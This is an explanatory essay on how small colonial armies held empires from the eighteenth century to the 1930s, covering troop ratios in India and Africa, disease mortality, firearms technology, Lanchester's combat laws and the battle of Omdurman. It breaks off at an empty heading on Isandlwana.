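# Colonial firepower and the size of garrisons: how few troops held an empire, and why they still needed local cooperation

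## What forces held colonies, and why were European soldiers scarce?

Between the middle of the eighteenth century and the Second World War, a few European states ruled most of South and South-East Asia and nearly all of Africa with small armies, recruited mostly in the colonies themselves. In *Costs of the second European expansion (18th-20th centuries)*, a lecture course available online as a rough transcript, the historian Bouda Etemad counts about 500,000 regular troops in the colonies of Asia and Africa around 1913, more than half of them in India. About 70 percent were locally recruited troops, whom the colonial powers enlisted from colonised peoples and put under European officers. Fewer than 160,000 of the soldiers were European, in colonies with a total population of several hundred million.

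### Conquest and holding

Soldiers conquered a colony by defeating the army that defended it. To hold it, they then had to get obedience, taxes and labour out of its inhabitants for decades. Better guns helped most when the enemy gathered in one place to fight, and much less when villages hid their grain from the tax collector, especially if thousands of them did so in the same month.

The standard example is Afghanistan, where a British and Indian army entered Kabul in 1839 almost unopposed, could not govern the country, and lost nearly the whole Kabul garrison on the retreat of January 1842. The Dutch had similar trouble for longer in Aceh, a sultanate in northern Sumatra that they invaded in 1873. According to *Disease Mortality during Dutch and American Colonial Counter-Insurgency Operations in Southeast Asia*, General van Heutsz crushed Acehnese resistance only in 1898–1904, by burning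 villages and killing selectively, and the province stayed restive even then.

The best-known measure of European expansion is the share of the world's land under European control, which measures conquest. The usual figures are 35 percent in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman (2015) recalculated the 1800 figure and got between 36 and 51 percent, depending on how much of the claimed territory is judged to have been under European control. The 1800 and 1914 figures also include Europe itself and former colonies such as the United States, which European garrisons no longer held.

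### Kinds of force

Metropolitan troops were soldiers from the colonising country, such as the British regiments that served in India and then went home. Locally recruited troops did most of the soldiering. The best known were the sepoys, Indian soldiers who served the East India Company, a trading business that governed much of India until 1858. France turned its West African fighters into a regular corps, the Senegalese riflemen, by a decree of 1857. Britain formed regular African regiments in West Africa in 1897 and in East and Central Africa in 1902. These men had uniforms, wages and sometimes a pension, and their rulers could send them to other colonies.

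Levies were local forces outside the regular army, such as the Iraq Levies of the 1920s. Auxiliaries were less formally organized still, joining for a campaign and then returning to their usual work. Colonial police often carried rifles and lived in barracks, so any count of the troops in a colony depends on whether it includes them.

The mix of European and local troops varied widely. For India in 1862, *The health of the armies in British India, 1850 to 1940* (Gawkrodger, 2025) lists 70,489 European rank and file with 3,962 European officers, 108,382 officers and men of the Indian regiments, and 11,652 in a separate Punjab force that guarded the north-west frontier under a civil commissioner. The European share was unusually high because Britain had more than doubled its European troops after the rebellion of 1857–58, in which much of the East India Company's Bengal army rose against it.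 In 1850, by Etemad's count, Indians had made up nearly 90 percent of the army. French West Africa relied much more heavily on local soldiers. Charles Mangin, a French officer who campaigned for a larger African army, estimated early in the twentieth century that the only metropolitan French unit there was one battalion of 450 men at Dakar, alongside 12,500 locally recruited soldiers.

Algeria was the main exception. France conquered it from 1830 with an army more than 90 percent French. Etemad says this was because Paris hoped to fill the country with settlers and feared that Muslim recruits would turn their weapons on the French. Algeria tied down French troops permanently. Between 1880 and 1903 France kept 70,000 to 80,000 men there, more metropolitan troops than in the rest of its empire together.

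A battalion, the basic infantry unit, had around 1,000 men in India in 1857, though the one at Dakar had fewer than half that. A cavalry regiment in India had about 670 men. A cavalry squadron was part of a regiment and usually had 100 to 200 riders. A Royal Air Force squadron in the 1920s had about a dozen aircraft, with their crews and mechanics.

### The new tools

Over the nineteenth century these forces acquired equipment that earlier conquerors had lacked. The historian Daniel Headrick (2010), in *Imperialism and Technology*, names steamboats, steamships, rifles, quinine and the telegraph as the key technologies of the century. With the machine gun, the railway and the aeroplane added, the rough dates of their arrival in the colonies are these:

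- River steamers, from the 1820s, which could carry guns and troops upstream.
- Quinine, from the 1830s and 1840s, a drug against malaria.
- The telegraph, from the 1850s within India, with an undersea cable link to Britain in 1870.
- Colonial railways, from 1853 in India and mostly after 1880 in tropical Africa.
- Breech-loading rifles, from the 1860s. A soldier loaded them at the rear of the barrel, so he could fire faster and do it lying down.
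- The Maxim gun, 1884, which used its own recoil to reload.
- Aircraft. Italy dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and Britain began to use aeroplanes to police colonies from about 1919.

### Disease

Illness killed far more European soldiers than battle did. Gawkrodger reports that during the rebellion of 1857–58, 586 of the 9,467 deaths in the European army in India were deaths in action. The remaining 94 percent covers everyone who did not die in action, so it presumably includes men who died later of wounds as well as those who died of disease. Etemad's lectures give the same percentages, 6 for combat and 94 for illness, but apply them to the conquest of India as a whole. The match is suspiciously exact, and Gawkrodger's narrower dating is safer because it rests on actual counts.

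In a unit that saw hard fighting, the numbers killed by battle and by disease were closer. The 84th Regiment, which fought its way to Lucknow, lost 115 men to the enemy in the year to March 1858 and 164 to cholera, heatstroke, dysentery and other illness. But over longer periods, disease killed far more men than battle did. Among British officers in India between 1814 and 1833, it killed twenty times as many.

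Philip Curtin (1990), in *Death by migration*, used the term "relocation cost" for the extra deaths that came from moving a soldier from Europe to the tropics, which can be expressed as a multiple of the death rate in barracks at home. *The Geographical Distribution of Health and Disease*, a mid-nineteenth-century medical paper, reports that French troops in Algeria died at a rate of 77.8 per 1,000 a year between 1837 and 1846, compared with 19.5 in France. Some other postings had much higher death rates.

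| Troops | Period | Death rate as a multiple of the rate at home | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, West African coast | 1830s | 30 | Etemad |
| Dutch, Aceh | at its peak | more than 10 | *Disease Mortality during Dutch and American Colonial Counter-Insurgency Operations in Southeast Asia* |
| French, West Africa | 1830s | 8 | Etemad |
| British, Bengal | 1830s | almost 5 | Etemad |
| French, Algeria | 1837–46 | 4 | *The Geographical Distribution of Health and Disease* |

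The lecture transcript is rough, so its multiples of the home death rate need checking. British infantry of the line at home died at 18.5 per 1,000 a year in the early 1830s. Gawkrodger puts the rate for the Company's European soldiers in Bengal at 73.8 per 1,000 between 1825 and 1844, which is four times the home rate and close to Etemad's "almost 5". For British soldiers in West Africa, the transcript elsewhere gives a death rate of 48.3 percent, or 26 times the home rate. It dates this figure to the 1920s and 1930s, which must be a slip for the 1820s and 1830s, because Etemad also says that the multiple had fallen to two or three by the First World War. The French multiple of eight would mean roughly 156 deaths per 1,000 a year, given the French home rate, but the lectures are the only source for it.

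Local soldiers survived much better. Between 1825 and 1844, sepoys died at a rate of 18 per 1,000 a year and the East India Company's European soldiers at 54, although the army's records sometimes missed sepoys who died on leave. Men who had grown up with malaria had some immunity, and those who had died of it young never became recruits.

Curtin found that death rates among European troops overseas fell by 85 to 95 percent between the 1820s–30s and the First World War. The decline was steepest early on. *Relocation Costs in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2010 online edition), a chapter of the same book, compares 1837–46 with 1859–68 and finds that annual deaths fell by 61 per 1,000 in Algeria, 45 in Jamaica and 31 in India. It cautions that frequent warfare in the earlier decade may have inflated the Algerian and Indian figures. These declines came before germ theory, and Curtin credits them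 to army doctors who applied what they had learned from experience. In a review of the book, Milton Lewis thought more attention should have gone to another cause, a change in enlistment law in the late 1840s that left the army with fewer old soldiers.

Historians dispute how much of this was due to quinine. Headrick stresses its use as prophylaxis, in regular doses taken before infection. Etemad doubts that it helped the conquerors much, because doctors used it inconsistently, could not tell malaria from other fevers until the early twentieth century, did not know the right dose, and recommended it mostly for men who were already ill. On this view, the drug saved lives mainly after the conquests. Curtin gives it more credit, pointing to a 60 percent fall in malaria deaths among troops in Madras between the 1840s and the 1860s. Quinine cannot explain the conquest of India, because the Company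 already ruled most of it when doctors adopted the drug, but it could have mattered in tropical Africa, where the main conquests came after 1880.

Armies also differed in how well they used what they knew about disease. *The Best in the World*, an 1898 report of a speech by the head of the British army's medical department, compares eighteen French with eighteen British expeditions to hot climates since 1860 and puts French losses from disease at a little over four times the British. The figure needs discounting for the boasting of the period, of the kind found in *The Hospital*.

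### Money and men

In India, the death rates of European and Indian soldiers converged in the mid-1870s. After that, Britain had little health reason to prefer Indian troops, but it continued to rely on them.

European soldiers were scarce in the colonies partly because they were expensive. In the mid-nineteenth century, by Etemad's estimate, a European soldier cost about three times as much in India as at home, and on the eve of the First World War a Senegalese rifleman cost France less than half as much as a Frenchman. Britain also had few men to spare. The whole British Army had 227,005 men in 1861, and about a third of them were already in India. Army doctors rejected a quarter of the recruits they examined in 1860 and more than two-fifths in 1865. When the East India Company still had its own European regiments, it had to compete with the Crown for the same young men and then lost some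 of them on the six-month voyage.

Parliaments disliked voting money for colonial wars, so governments mostly found it elsewhere. Indian revenues paid for the conquest and defence of India, including the British regiments stationed there. The Dutch taxed Java to pay for the conquest of the other islands. Etemad puts the cost of some 150 colonial campaigns in the second half of the nineteenth century at 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the colonising powers' national product. By contrast, British taxpayers paid the enormous cost of the South African war of 1899–1902.

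### Headrick's thesis and his second thoughts

When European soldiers are scarce and expensive, anything that lets each of them kill more, move faster or live longer makes an empire cheaper. Headrick made that case in *The Tools of Empire* (1981). He complained that historians had argued endlessly about why Europeans wanted colonies but had taken it for granted that they had the means. He identified those means as steam, medicine and firearms. He later wrote that the revolution in firearms in particular made the expansion of the nineteenth century "cheap, easy, and rapid".

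Headrick also came to worry about what readers did with the idea. His *Power over Peoples* covers the fifteenth century to the Iraq war and describes many cases where the better-armed side made no progress, because its technology worked only in a particular environment or because the people under attack responded in ways the attackers had not expected. He concluded that power over people is often "ephemeral", even if power over nature may be permanent. He judged that tactics and organisation explain the British conquest of India better than weapons do. Hoffman counts drill, supply and administration as technology along with guns, so some of the disagreement is about what the word means.

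A review in Connections found the two books complementary, but objected that Headrick still underestimates what Indians and native Americans contributed to keeping European empires going. The objection concerns how colonies were held, where his evidence is thinnest. *Possessing the World* (Etemad 2007), the book-length study of the same questions, gives more weight to local manpower, and an H-Net reviewer welcomed it as a corrective to technological determinism. Etemad's strongest evidence is that the population under colonial rule grew from 25 million in 1760 to more than 200 million by 1830, before the telegraph, the breech-loader or any dependable use of quinine. Locally recruited soldiers, armed with muskets and paid from local taxes, carried out most of this expansion. The case for the importance of industrial tools therefore has to rest on later evidence, from Africa after 1880 and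 from the number of soldiers each colony needed once the fighting was over.

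## How many soldiers did it take per subject, and did the number fall?

The garrison ratio is the number of soldiers stationed in a territory for every 1,000 inhabitants. Etemad puts the number of soldiers in India around 1913 at about 280,000, for a population of 315 million. That is 0.89 per 1,000, or roughly one soldier for every 1,100 people. The soldier count includes Indian soldiers but not police.

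The ratio is far lower if only British soldiers are counted. Hansard's *British and Indian Troops* prints the breakdown of the 1913 army in India that the government gave Parliament. Its columns add up to 76,244 British and 154,437 Indian combatants, which means there were 0.24 British soldiers per 1,000 people, or one for every 4,100.

The two groups total 230,681, or 0.73 per 1,000, which is about 50,000 men short of Etemad's total. Non-combatants may explain the gap. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the Indian Army had 45,660 non-combatants and 34,767 reservists in 1914. The commander-in-chief's summary, in The Long, Long Trail's *Despatch from India in March 1919* (1919), leaves out the reservists and another 38,000 volunteers. 1914-1918-online's *Warfare 1914-1918 (India)* separately lists 20,000 soldiers whom India's princes maintained for imperial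 service. Counting everybody gives about 375,000 men, or 1.2 per 1,000. The ratio for one country at one date therefore ranges from 0.24 to 1.2 depending on who is counted, and a comparison between dates means little unless it counts the same people at both.

Etemad's figure of half a million soldiers for the whole colonial world comes to about 1 per 1,000 subjects, or about 0.3 counting only Europeans. (The population given in the lecture transcript, "some 500,000 people", is plainly a slip for 500 million.) Local recruits made up 70 percent of the soldiers overall, with two-thirds in India, 70 percent in the Dutch East Indies and over 90 percent in British tropical Africa. In the Belgian Congo, fewer than 450 European officers commanded an army of about 16,000. The Dutch had some 10,000 European soldiers among 50 million Indonesians, or 0.2 per 1,000, and about 0.7 per 1,000 with local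 troops included.

### India before and after the rebellion

India has the longest run of figures. John Morley, the minister responsible for India, supplied most of them in a written answer in Hansard (1908). In the table below, the figures for 1845 come from a contemporary count on The Victorian Web, and those for 1913 and 1923 come from the later parliamentary statement. None of the figures in the table includes police.

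| Year | British and other European troops | Indian troops | Total | European share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 41,827 | 235,684 | 277,511 | 15% |
| 1856 | 45,104 | 235,221 | 280,325 | 16% |
| 1863 | 76,085 | 121,775 | 197,860 | 38% |
| 1868 | 61,897 | 119,169 | 181,066 | 34% |
| 1883–84 | 63,065 | 126,019 | 189,084 | 33% |
| 1897–98 | 76,376 | 143,190 | 219,566 | 35% |
| 1907–08 | 76,019 | 152,411 | 228,430 | 33% |
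| 1913 | 76,244 | 154,437 | 230,681 | 33% |
| 1923, after planned cuts | 63,039 | 138,828 | 201,867 | 31% |

Etemad's figure of 350,000 men for 1850 is well above the rest of the series. The lower level is safer to use, since *The constitution and powers of the Government of India* also gives about 280,000 for 1857, including local forces.

The army shrank by 35 percent between 1856 and 1868 for a political reason. After the rebellion, the British rebuilt the Indian regiments at about half their old strength. The army then grew by more than a fifth between 1868 and 1913, even after allowing for the Hyderabad contingent, a force of about 8,600 that Morley's earlier figures omit. In those decades India acquired most of its railways, a cable to London and breech-loading rifles.

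Population growth roughly cancelled the increase. The 1881 census counted about 254 million people, which gives a ratio of 0.78 soldiers per 1,000 people for 1883–84 with the Hyderabad troops included, compared with 0.73 in 1913. There is no census for 1856. If India then had between 200 and 250 million people, the ratio was between 1.1 and 1.4, so most of the fall came before the new equipment had spread. The number of British soldiers per 1,000 people rose slightly, from around 0.2 to 0.24.

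Railways and rifles may still have reduced the number of troops needed. After 1857 the British trusted their Indian soldiers less, and without railways they might have wanted far more than 76,000 British troops. The troop counts are not enough to tell whether they would have.

Some of the soldiers no longer counted in the army after 1857 may have become policemen. Sir Charles Wood, one of Morley's predecessors, told the Commons in 1865 that the Indian part of the army had fallen from 265,000 before the rebellion to 114,000, according to Hansard. (His figure for the old army is 30,000 higher than Morley's.) The member questioning him had given a total of 274,713 for Indian troops, police and "other Native organized levies", which implies that about 160,000 men were serving outside the regular regiments. Wood replied that the police had not grown much, that about 40,000 of them had carried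 arms exactly like soldiers before the rebellion, and that the government was now taking their muskets away. By his account, the number of armed Indians in British service fell by well over half, but the questioner's total for all Indians under the government's orders was still about as large as the old army.

Besides holding India down, the army guarded the north-west frontier, and by 1913 Britain had equipped six infantry divisions and six cavalry brigades from it for war. Between 1897–98 and 1902–03 the number of British soldiers in India fell by 22 percent, from 76,376 to 59,497, because many had gone to fight in South Africa, China and Somaliland. India stayed quiet during that time, which suggests that part of the garrison was there for use elsewhere. The evidence is weak, though, because the gap lasted only a few years and would-be rebels could expect the regiments to return.

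The figures for 1923 better fit the idea that machines replaced men. Indian cavalry had fallen from 24,156 to 10,962 since 1913, while the army had added a tank corps, an air force and a much larger signals service. Planned cuts would bring the total to 12 percent below that of 1913, a modest reduction compared with the one Britain attempted in Iraq in the same years.

### Africa in 1910 and 1930

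Tropical Africa is harder to compare over time. European powers had no garrisons in most of it until they conquered it, and by then they already had steamships, quinine and machine guns, so there are few earlier garrisons to compare with. The comparison can still show whether armies went on shrinking once colonial rule was in place, and how much they differed between empires at the same date.

*Imperialism of jackals and lions* (Alexopoulou and Frankema, 2024) compiles figures for eleven territories, counting French West Africa, a federation of colonies, as one. The ratios below include locally recruited soldiers but not police.

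| Territory | Per 1,000, 1910 | Per 1,000, 1930 | Soldiers, 1910 | Soldiers, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3,440 | 3,513 |
| Uganda | 0.2 | 0.2 | 800 | 720 |
| Kenya | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1,200 | 1,440 |
| Gold Coast | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1,400 | 1,273 |
| Sierra Leone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 970 | 385 |
| Gambia | 0.7 | 0.7 | 126 | 152 |
| Nyasaland | 0.1 | 0.4 | 220 | 800 |
| British African average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1,165 | 1,183 |
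| French West Africa, permanent force | 1.0 | 0.9 | 11,890 | 13,000 |
| French West Africa, with conscripts | 1.0 | 3.3 | 11,890 | 48,000 |
| Belgian Congo | 1.9 | 1.7 | 16,333 | 16,000 |
| Mozambique | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4,600 | 3,500 |
| Angola | 4.1 | 2.2 | 11,000 | 6,740 |

Most of the ratios fell. In the seven British colonies, this was because the number of inhabitants rose while the total number of soldiers barely changed, from 8,156 in 1910 to 8,283 in 1930. Population growth also lowered the ratio in the Congo, which lost 2 percent of its soldiers, and in French West Africa, where the permanent force gained about a thousand men but its ratio slipped from 1.0 to 0.9.

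The apparent halving in Nigeria is mostly due to rounding. Its population in 1930 was about 24 million, so it had 0.146 soldiers per 1,000 people, which rounds down to 0.1. The 1910 ratio would round up to 0.2 for any population below 23 million, so the true fall may have been quite small. The British average can also mislead, because it gives Gambia, with its 126 soldiers, the same weight as Nigeria. The rounded ratios imply that the seven colonies together had roughly 40 million people in 1930 and about 0.2 soldiers per 1,000.

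In Nyasaland, now Malawi, the garrison instead grew from 220 to 800 men over the same twenty years and under the same empire, and the ratio rose from 0.1 to 0.4.

Angola is the clearest case of a real reduction, with 39 percent fewer soldiers in 1930 than in 1910. But in 1910 the Portuguese were still conquering it. They fought the Dembo people north-east of Luanda until 1920, and only then claimed to control the whole country. The historian René Pélissier counted 121 military campaigns in Mozambique between 1854 and 1918. Portugal's African army rose from about 8,000 men at the end of the nineteenth century to 15,600 in 1910, then fell to 10,240 in 1930, in line with the fighting. Alexopoulou and Frankema do credit Angola's railways with letting it keep a larger army at lower cost after the First World War, but this technology affected the cost of the garrison more than its size.

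### The difference between empires

In 1910 Angola had about twenty times as many soldiers per head as Nigeria, and in 1930 it still had about fifteen times as many. The changes within each territory in the table over those two decades were much smaller. The steepest fall, in Sierra Leone, was by a factor of less than three.

If weapons determined how many soldiers a colony needed, powers with similar weapons should have needed similar numbers. Poor weapons may account for some of Angola's excess, since Portuguese officers complained of poor equipment and untrained recruits, and a badly armed force has to be bigger. They do much less to explain why French West Africa, which shared a long border with Nigeria, had five times Nigeria's ratio of soldiers to subjects in 1910, before general conscription. British colonies also differed from one another. Gambia's ratio was more than three times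 Nigeria's, probably because even a very small colony needs a company of soldiers.

Alexopoulou and Frankema attribute much of the difference to the size of the British Empire, which could send troops from one possession to another, something Portugal mostly could not do. They also compare recruitment. British forces in Africa were small, paid above the civilian wage and could choose among volunteers, while the Portuguese paid chiefs to deliver recruits, many of whom were coerced. Technology can be only one of the causes, whatever their relative importance.

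The military's share of government spending is a check on the headcounts because it does not depend on population estimates. In 1913 the armed forces took 36 percent of government spending in Angola and 30 percent in Mozambique, against an average of just under 10 percent in British Africa. By 1930 the shares had fallen to 10.7 percent in Angola, 19.8 percent in Mozambique and an average of 4.8 percent in British Africa.

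Counting police changes this picture. They took another 5 to 8 percent of the budget in British Africa between the wars, but only about 2 percent in Angola, where the army did much of the policing. Alexopoulou and Frankema judge that including police would still leave a large gap in spending per head. But army and police together took about 13 percent of Angola's budget in 1930, compared with 10 to 13 percent in Britain's colonies. Some of Nigeria's very low ratio must reflect a British preference for policemen over soldiers, and the 1910 contrast is more reliable than the one for 1930.

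### People nobody counted

The number of inhabitants is often the least reliable figure in the ratio. Colonial governments had too few officials to count people properly, and chiefs deliberately under-reported their populations. The undercount was probably worst in districts that the government did not yet control. Better counting can therefore make the ratio of soldiers to inhabitants appear to fall. If an early census misses a third of the population and a later one misses nobody, the first ratio is 50% too high, and the ratio then drops by a third even if the numbers of soldiers and inhabitants stay the same. To avoid this, Alexopoulou and Frankema use estimates projected backwards from the censuses of the 1950s. This improves their figures, but the trend between 1910 and 1930 then depends on the population growth rate that the estimators assumed.

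The table also leaves out some armed men. Large parts of Mozambique belonged to private companies that had charters to tax and police the inhabitants and kept their own forces. Counting those forces would bring Mozambique's ratio closer to Angola's. Hack and Rettig (2006), in *Imperial Systems of Power, Colonial Forces*, argue that a "colonial army" should also include the men who enforced the orders of local authorities under European rule. In the Dutch East Indies, some officials relied on village toughs called *jagos*. In East Timor, the Portuguese raised levies through local chiefs into the twentieth century. Strength returns did not count such men, so a colony that governed through chiefs looks more lightly held than it felt to its inhabitants.

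Other counts are too high. France introduced conscription in West Africa in 1912 and extended it in 1919, taking about 11,000 men a year for three years' service. The conscripts raised the 1930 ratio from 0.9 to 3.3, but France wanted them largely for its own wars and its other colonies. It had already called up 170,000 West Africans during the First World War. The lower figure better measures what it took to hold the territory. In Angola, official statistics listed more than 100,000 soldiers by the mid-1930s, which would be over 30 per 1,000, but most of these men were in effect forced labourers. Portugal and other powers used army recruits on public works to get round the 1930 international convention against forced labour.

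### European soldiers and Algeria

The total number of European soldiers overseas rose in the nineteenth century, although the claim that technology let Europe rule with fewer soldiers is often about European ones. Bosma (2009), in *European colonial soldiers in the nineteenth century*, estimates average overseas garrisons of 154,500 Europeans for 1815–50 and 251,000 for 1851–1900, excluding Russia's armies in Asia and the Caucasus. India accounts for much of the increase. The Dutch nearly doubled their European force in the East Indies, from 7,000 to 13,000. According to Bosma and Kolnberger, the Indian rebellion frightened the Dutch authorities into sending more men there.

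These are loose estimates. Bosma bases the British totals partly on an assumption that half the army served abroad. He also counts 9,000 Portuguese soldiers in the colonies, but Alexopoulou and Frankema report that only 374 of about 8,000 men in the colonial army were registered as European, so his figure seems to cover the whole army, not just its European soldiers. The number of subjects rose faster than the number of soldiers, from about 200 million in 1830 to about 500 million in 1913, so the number of European soldiers per subject probably fell across the colonial world as a whole, though not in India.

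Algeria is the extreme case. Bosma gives an average of 60,406 troops there between 1831 and 1850, and 100,000 in the 1840s, a third of the French army. From 1880 to 1903 France kept 70,000 to 80,000 men there, fewer than at the height of the conquest, for a population of only about four million. That is 17 to 20 soldiers per 1,000 people, around twenty times the Indian ratio.

Some of the troops in Algeria were a reserve, since France used it as a base for expeditions to Tunisia, the Sahara and Morocco. Even if half were there for that purpose, the ratio of soldiers to subjects would still be eight or more times that of French West Africa in 1910. France had access to the same rifles and artillery for both territories, but Algeria was much easier to reinforce and was the one France had tried to fill with settlers.

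## How did machine guns let small columns defeat larger armies?

A garrison of one soldier for every thousand inhabitants was safe only if it could defeat a rebel force many times its size. European-led troops had often done this with drill and cannon. From about 1870 they relied increasingly on rifles, and from the late 1880s on machine guns as well.

### From the musket to the Maxim

Until the 1830s, British infantry carried a musket much like the one their army had used at Blenheim in 1704, according to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of a 1979 article by Headrick. The soldier poured powder down the muzzle and then rammed in a lead ball. Minton, in a blog post about a lecture by the historian David Olusoga, gives the rate as two rounds a minute, or three for a well-trained man. The percussion cap then made the muzzle-loader more reliable, and rifling (spiral grooves in the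 barrel that spin the bullet) made it more accurate, but neither made loading much faster.

Breech-loading let soldiers fire faster, especially with a metal cartridge that held bullet, powder and cap in one piece. The Martini-Henry, a British army rifle from 1871, had a lever under the stock that opened and closed the breech, and a trained man could fire it twelve times a minute. The magazine rifles of the late 1880s held several cartridges, which the soldier loaded one after another by working a bolt.

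Earlier machine guns such as the Gatling needed a man to turn a crank, but the Maxim was powered by its own recoil. When a round fired, the barrel and bolt slid back a short distance locked together. The bolt then unlocked and continued back alone, pulling out the empty case, drawing a new cartridge from a canvas belt and cocking the firing pin. A spring pushed the parts forward with the new round in place, and the gun kept firing as long as the gunner pressed the trigger. The cycle works only if every shot recoils with about the same force, so the design became practical only once cartridges were made in factories. At 550 to 600 rounds a minute, the gun emptied a 250-round belt in under half a minute, and it needed a water jacket to cool the barrel.

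Against a charge, range matters as much as rate, because it decides how long the attackers are under fire. Winston Churchill, in *The River War*, an account of the British campaign in Sudan in 1896–98, describes Sudanese infantry crossing rough ground at nearly seven miles an hour, or about 205 yards a minute. At that pace, one weapon could fire this many rounds before the attackers arrived:

| Weapon | Rounds a minute | Useful range in yards | Rounds fired during the charge |
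|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothbore musket | 2–3 | 100 | 1 |
| Martini-Henry | 12 | 400 | 23 |
| Magazine rifle | 10–15 | 800 | 39–58 |
| Maxim | 550–600 | 800 | 2,100–2,300 |

The musket's range is a rule of thumb, and 800 yards is the distance at which British fire stopped the first attack at Omdurman in 1898.

Men in battle fired more slowly than twelve rounds a minute and mostly missed. At that rate, the 600 or so British regulars who fought the Zulu at Isandlwana in 1879 could have fired one round for each of their 20,000 attackers in under three minutes. But one of them, a soldier named Williams, made his 70 rounds last most of the battle, according to a passage reposted on the blog Isegoria.

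Maxims added only modestly to the firepower of a large army and mattered more to a small column. One gun fired as many bullets as about fifty men with Martini-Henrys and took a crew of four, so the forty or so Maxims at Omdurman could match about 2,000 riflemen, in an army of nearly 26,000. In October 1893, near the Shangani river in what is now Zimbabwe, about 700 men of Cecil Rhodes's chartered British South Africa Company fought from inside a ring of wagons, with five Maxims that added the fire of some 250 rifles. They beat off several thousand Ndebele and lost only a handful of men.

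### What numbers are worth

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers trade off against weapons. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the derivation. Let A be the number of men in a small force and B the number in a large one. Each man in the small force disables *a* enemies a minute, and each man in the large force disables *b*. If everybody can see and shoot at the enemy, each side loses men at a rate that depends on how many opponents are firing:

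dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant through the battle. Its sign therefore never changes, so only the side with the smaller of aA² and bB² can fall to zero, and the other side wins. Under this square law, if B is ten times A, each man in the smaller force must be 100 times as effective as each of his opponents for the sides to be evenly matched.

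The linear law covers fighting in which extra men do not bring extra fire on each enemy, such as hand-to-hand combat, where men fight one against one, or shooting blindly into an area. The constant is then aA − bB, with the numbers of men not squared and *a* and *b* suitably redefined. A force outnumbered ten to one needs men only ten times as effective to match its enemy.

The linear law is a better guide than the square law to what happens when spearmen charge massed rifles. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) follows the usual convention of applying the square law to all direct fire, but that law assumes that everyone in the larger army can hurt someone in the smaller one. A spearman 500 yards away can't hurt anyone, and when the charge arrives, only its front ranks can reach the line. The defenders, meanwhile, have targets everywhere. MacKay models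 such a fight and finds that the small force wins at least the early stages if its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers (aA) is much larger than the enemy's (bB), which is the linear condition. If the larger force survives long enough to use its numbers, the square law takes over and the small force may still lose. The square law applies from the start against opponents who have rifles and cover.

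Under the square law, dividing an army also weakens it greatly. In MacKay's example, one side has twice as many men, but the other side's men are three times as effective. If the larger side fights all together, it wins, because its fighting strength is greater by four to three. If it arrives in two halves, one after the other, it loses both fights, and the smaller side still has nearly 60 percent of its men at the end.

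The equations fit some real battles better than others. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites an analysis in which the square law accounts for 99 percent of the variation in the figures from Iwo Jima in 1945, though the linear law accounts for 90 percent. The basic laws fit the tank battle of Kursk in 1943 badly. Colonial battles were often over in hours and left no running count of losses to test the laws against, so the laws are useful here mainly for showing which conditions of a fight mattered.

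### Omdurman, 1898

In 1885 followers of Muhammad Ahmad, a religious leader known as the Mahdi, took Khartoum from its Egyptian garrison and set up a state that ruled most of Sudan. Britain, which occupied Egypt, sent Herbert Kitchener to reconquer Sudan in 1896, and he built a railway to supply his army as it advanced. On 2 September 1898 the army stood with its back to the Nile outside Omdurman, the capital of the Mahdi's successor, the Khalifa Abdallahi.

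Churchill, who fought at Omdurman as a cavalry lieutenant, puts Kitchener's force at 8,200 British soldiers and 17,600 from the Egyptian army, many of whom were Sudanese. Locally recruited troops were therefore 68 percent of the force, and they filled four of its six infantry brigades. Another 2,500 Arab irregulars marched along the far bank. Some of the Sudanese had fought for the Khalifa until April, when Kitchener's army captured and enlisted them. The army had 80 artillery pieces, counting those on its gunboats, and 44 Maxims, although four belonged to a gunboat that sank on the way. Estimates of the Khalifa's army range from 35,000 to about 50,000, so he outnumbered Kitchener by two to one at most.

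The Khalifa began by sending about 14,000 men straight at the camp across an open plain. The artillery opened fire at about 3,000 yards. The British battalions, with magazine rifles, stopped the attack at 800 yards. The attackers came within 300 yards of the Sudanese battalions, which had only the single-shot Martini-Henry. This is the closest the battle comes to a test of one rifle against the other, although artillery and Maxims were firing too, and the attackers may have pressed harder in one place than in another. More than 2,000 of the attackers died. The British rifles grew so hot that the men swapped them for those of the reserve companies, and the Maxim crews refilled the guns' cooling jackets from the Cameron Highlanders' water bottles.

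The danger came later, when Kitchener marched on the city before he had beaten the Khalifa's reserves. A brigade of about 3,000 men under Hector MacDonald, most of them Sudanese, was left alone at the rear. Some 15,000 men attacked it from one side, then a second force attacked from another. MacDonald's men fired wildly and had about three rounds each left when the Lincolnshire Regiment arrived and drove the attackers off, firing some sixty rounds a man. Three artillery batteries and eight Maxims had not stopped the leading attackers from coming within 100 yards. Churchill thought the brigade's position would have been almost hopeless if the two attacks had come together. Because they came one after the other, as in MacKay's example, MacDonald could beat the first and turn his battalions to face the second.

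Churchill puts the Mahdist losses at 9,700 dead, 10,000 to 16,000 wounded and 5,000 prisoners. Kitchener's army had 482 killed and wounded. If the Khalifa had 50,000 men, each of Kitchener's soldiers disabled roughly 80 to 100 times as many enemies as each of the Khalifa's did. Under the square law, that advantage would have let Kitchener's army match a force nine or ten times its size, and the Khalifa's was only twice its size. The ratio overstates the effect of the rifles and Maxims, because it includes men hit by artillery and wounded men whom soldiers killed where they lay.

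The advantage in firepower disappeared at close quarters. The 21st Lancers, fewer than 400 men, charged with lance and sword into about 2,700 men waiting in a dry watercourse. In two minutes they lost 70 killed and wounded, about a seventh of the army's casualties that day. After they dismounted and opened fire with carbines, the enemy withdrew.

Kitchener also benefited greatly from the Khalifa's decision to attack at Omdurman. At the Atbara river in April, the Mahdist general Mahmud had kept his men behind a thorn fence and trenches, and Kitchener's infantry had to storm them. Kitchener's army had 559 men killed or wounded in that battle, most of them within half an hour, and killed about 3,000 Mahdists. It killed about twenty men for each casualty of its own at Omdurman, but only between five and six at the Atbara.

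### Isandlwana, 1879

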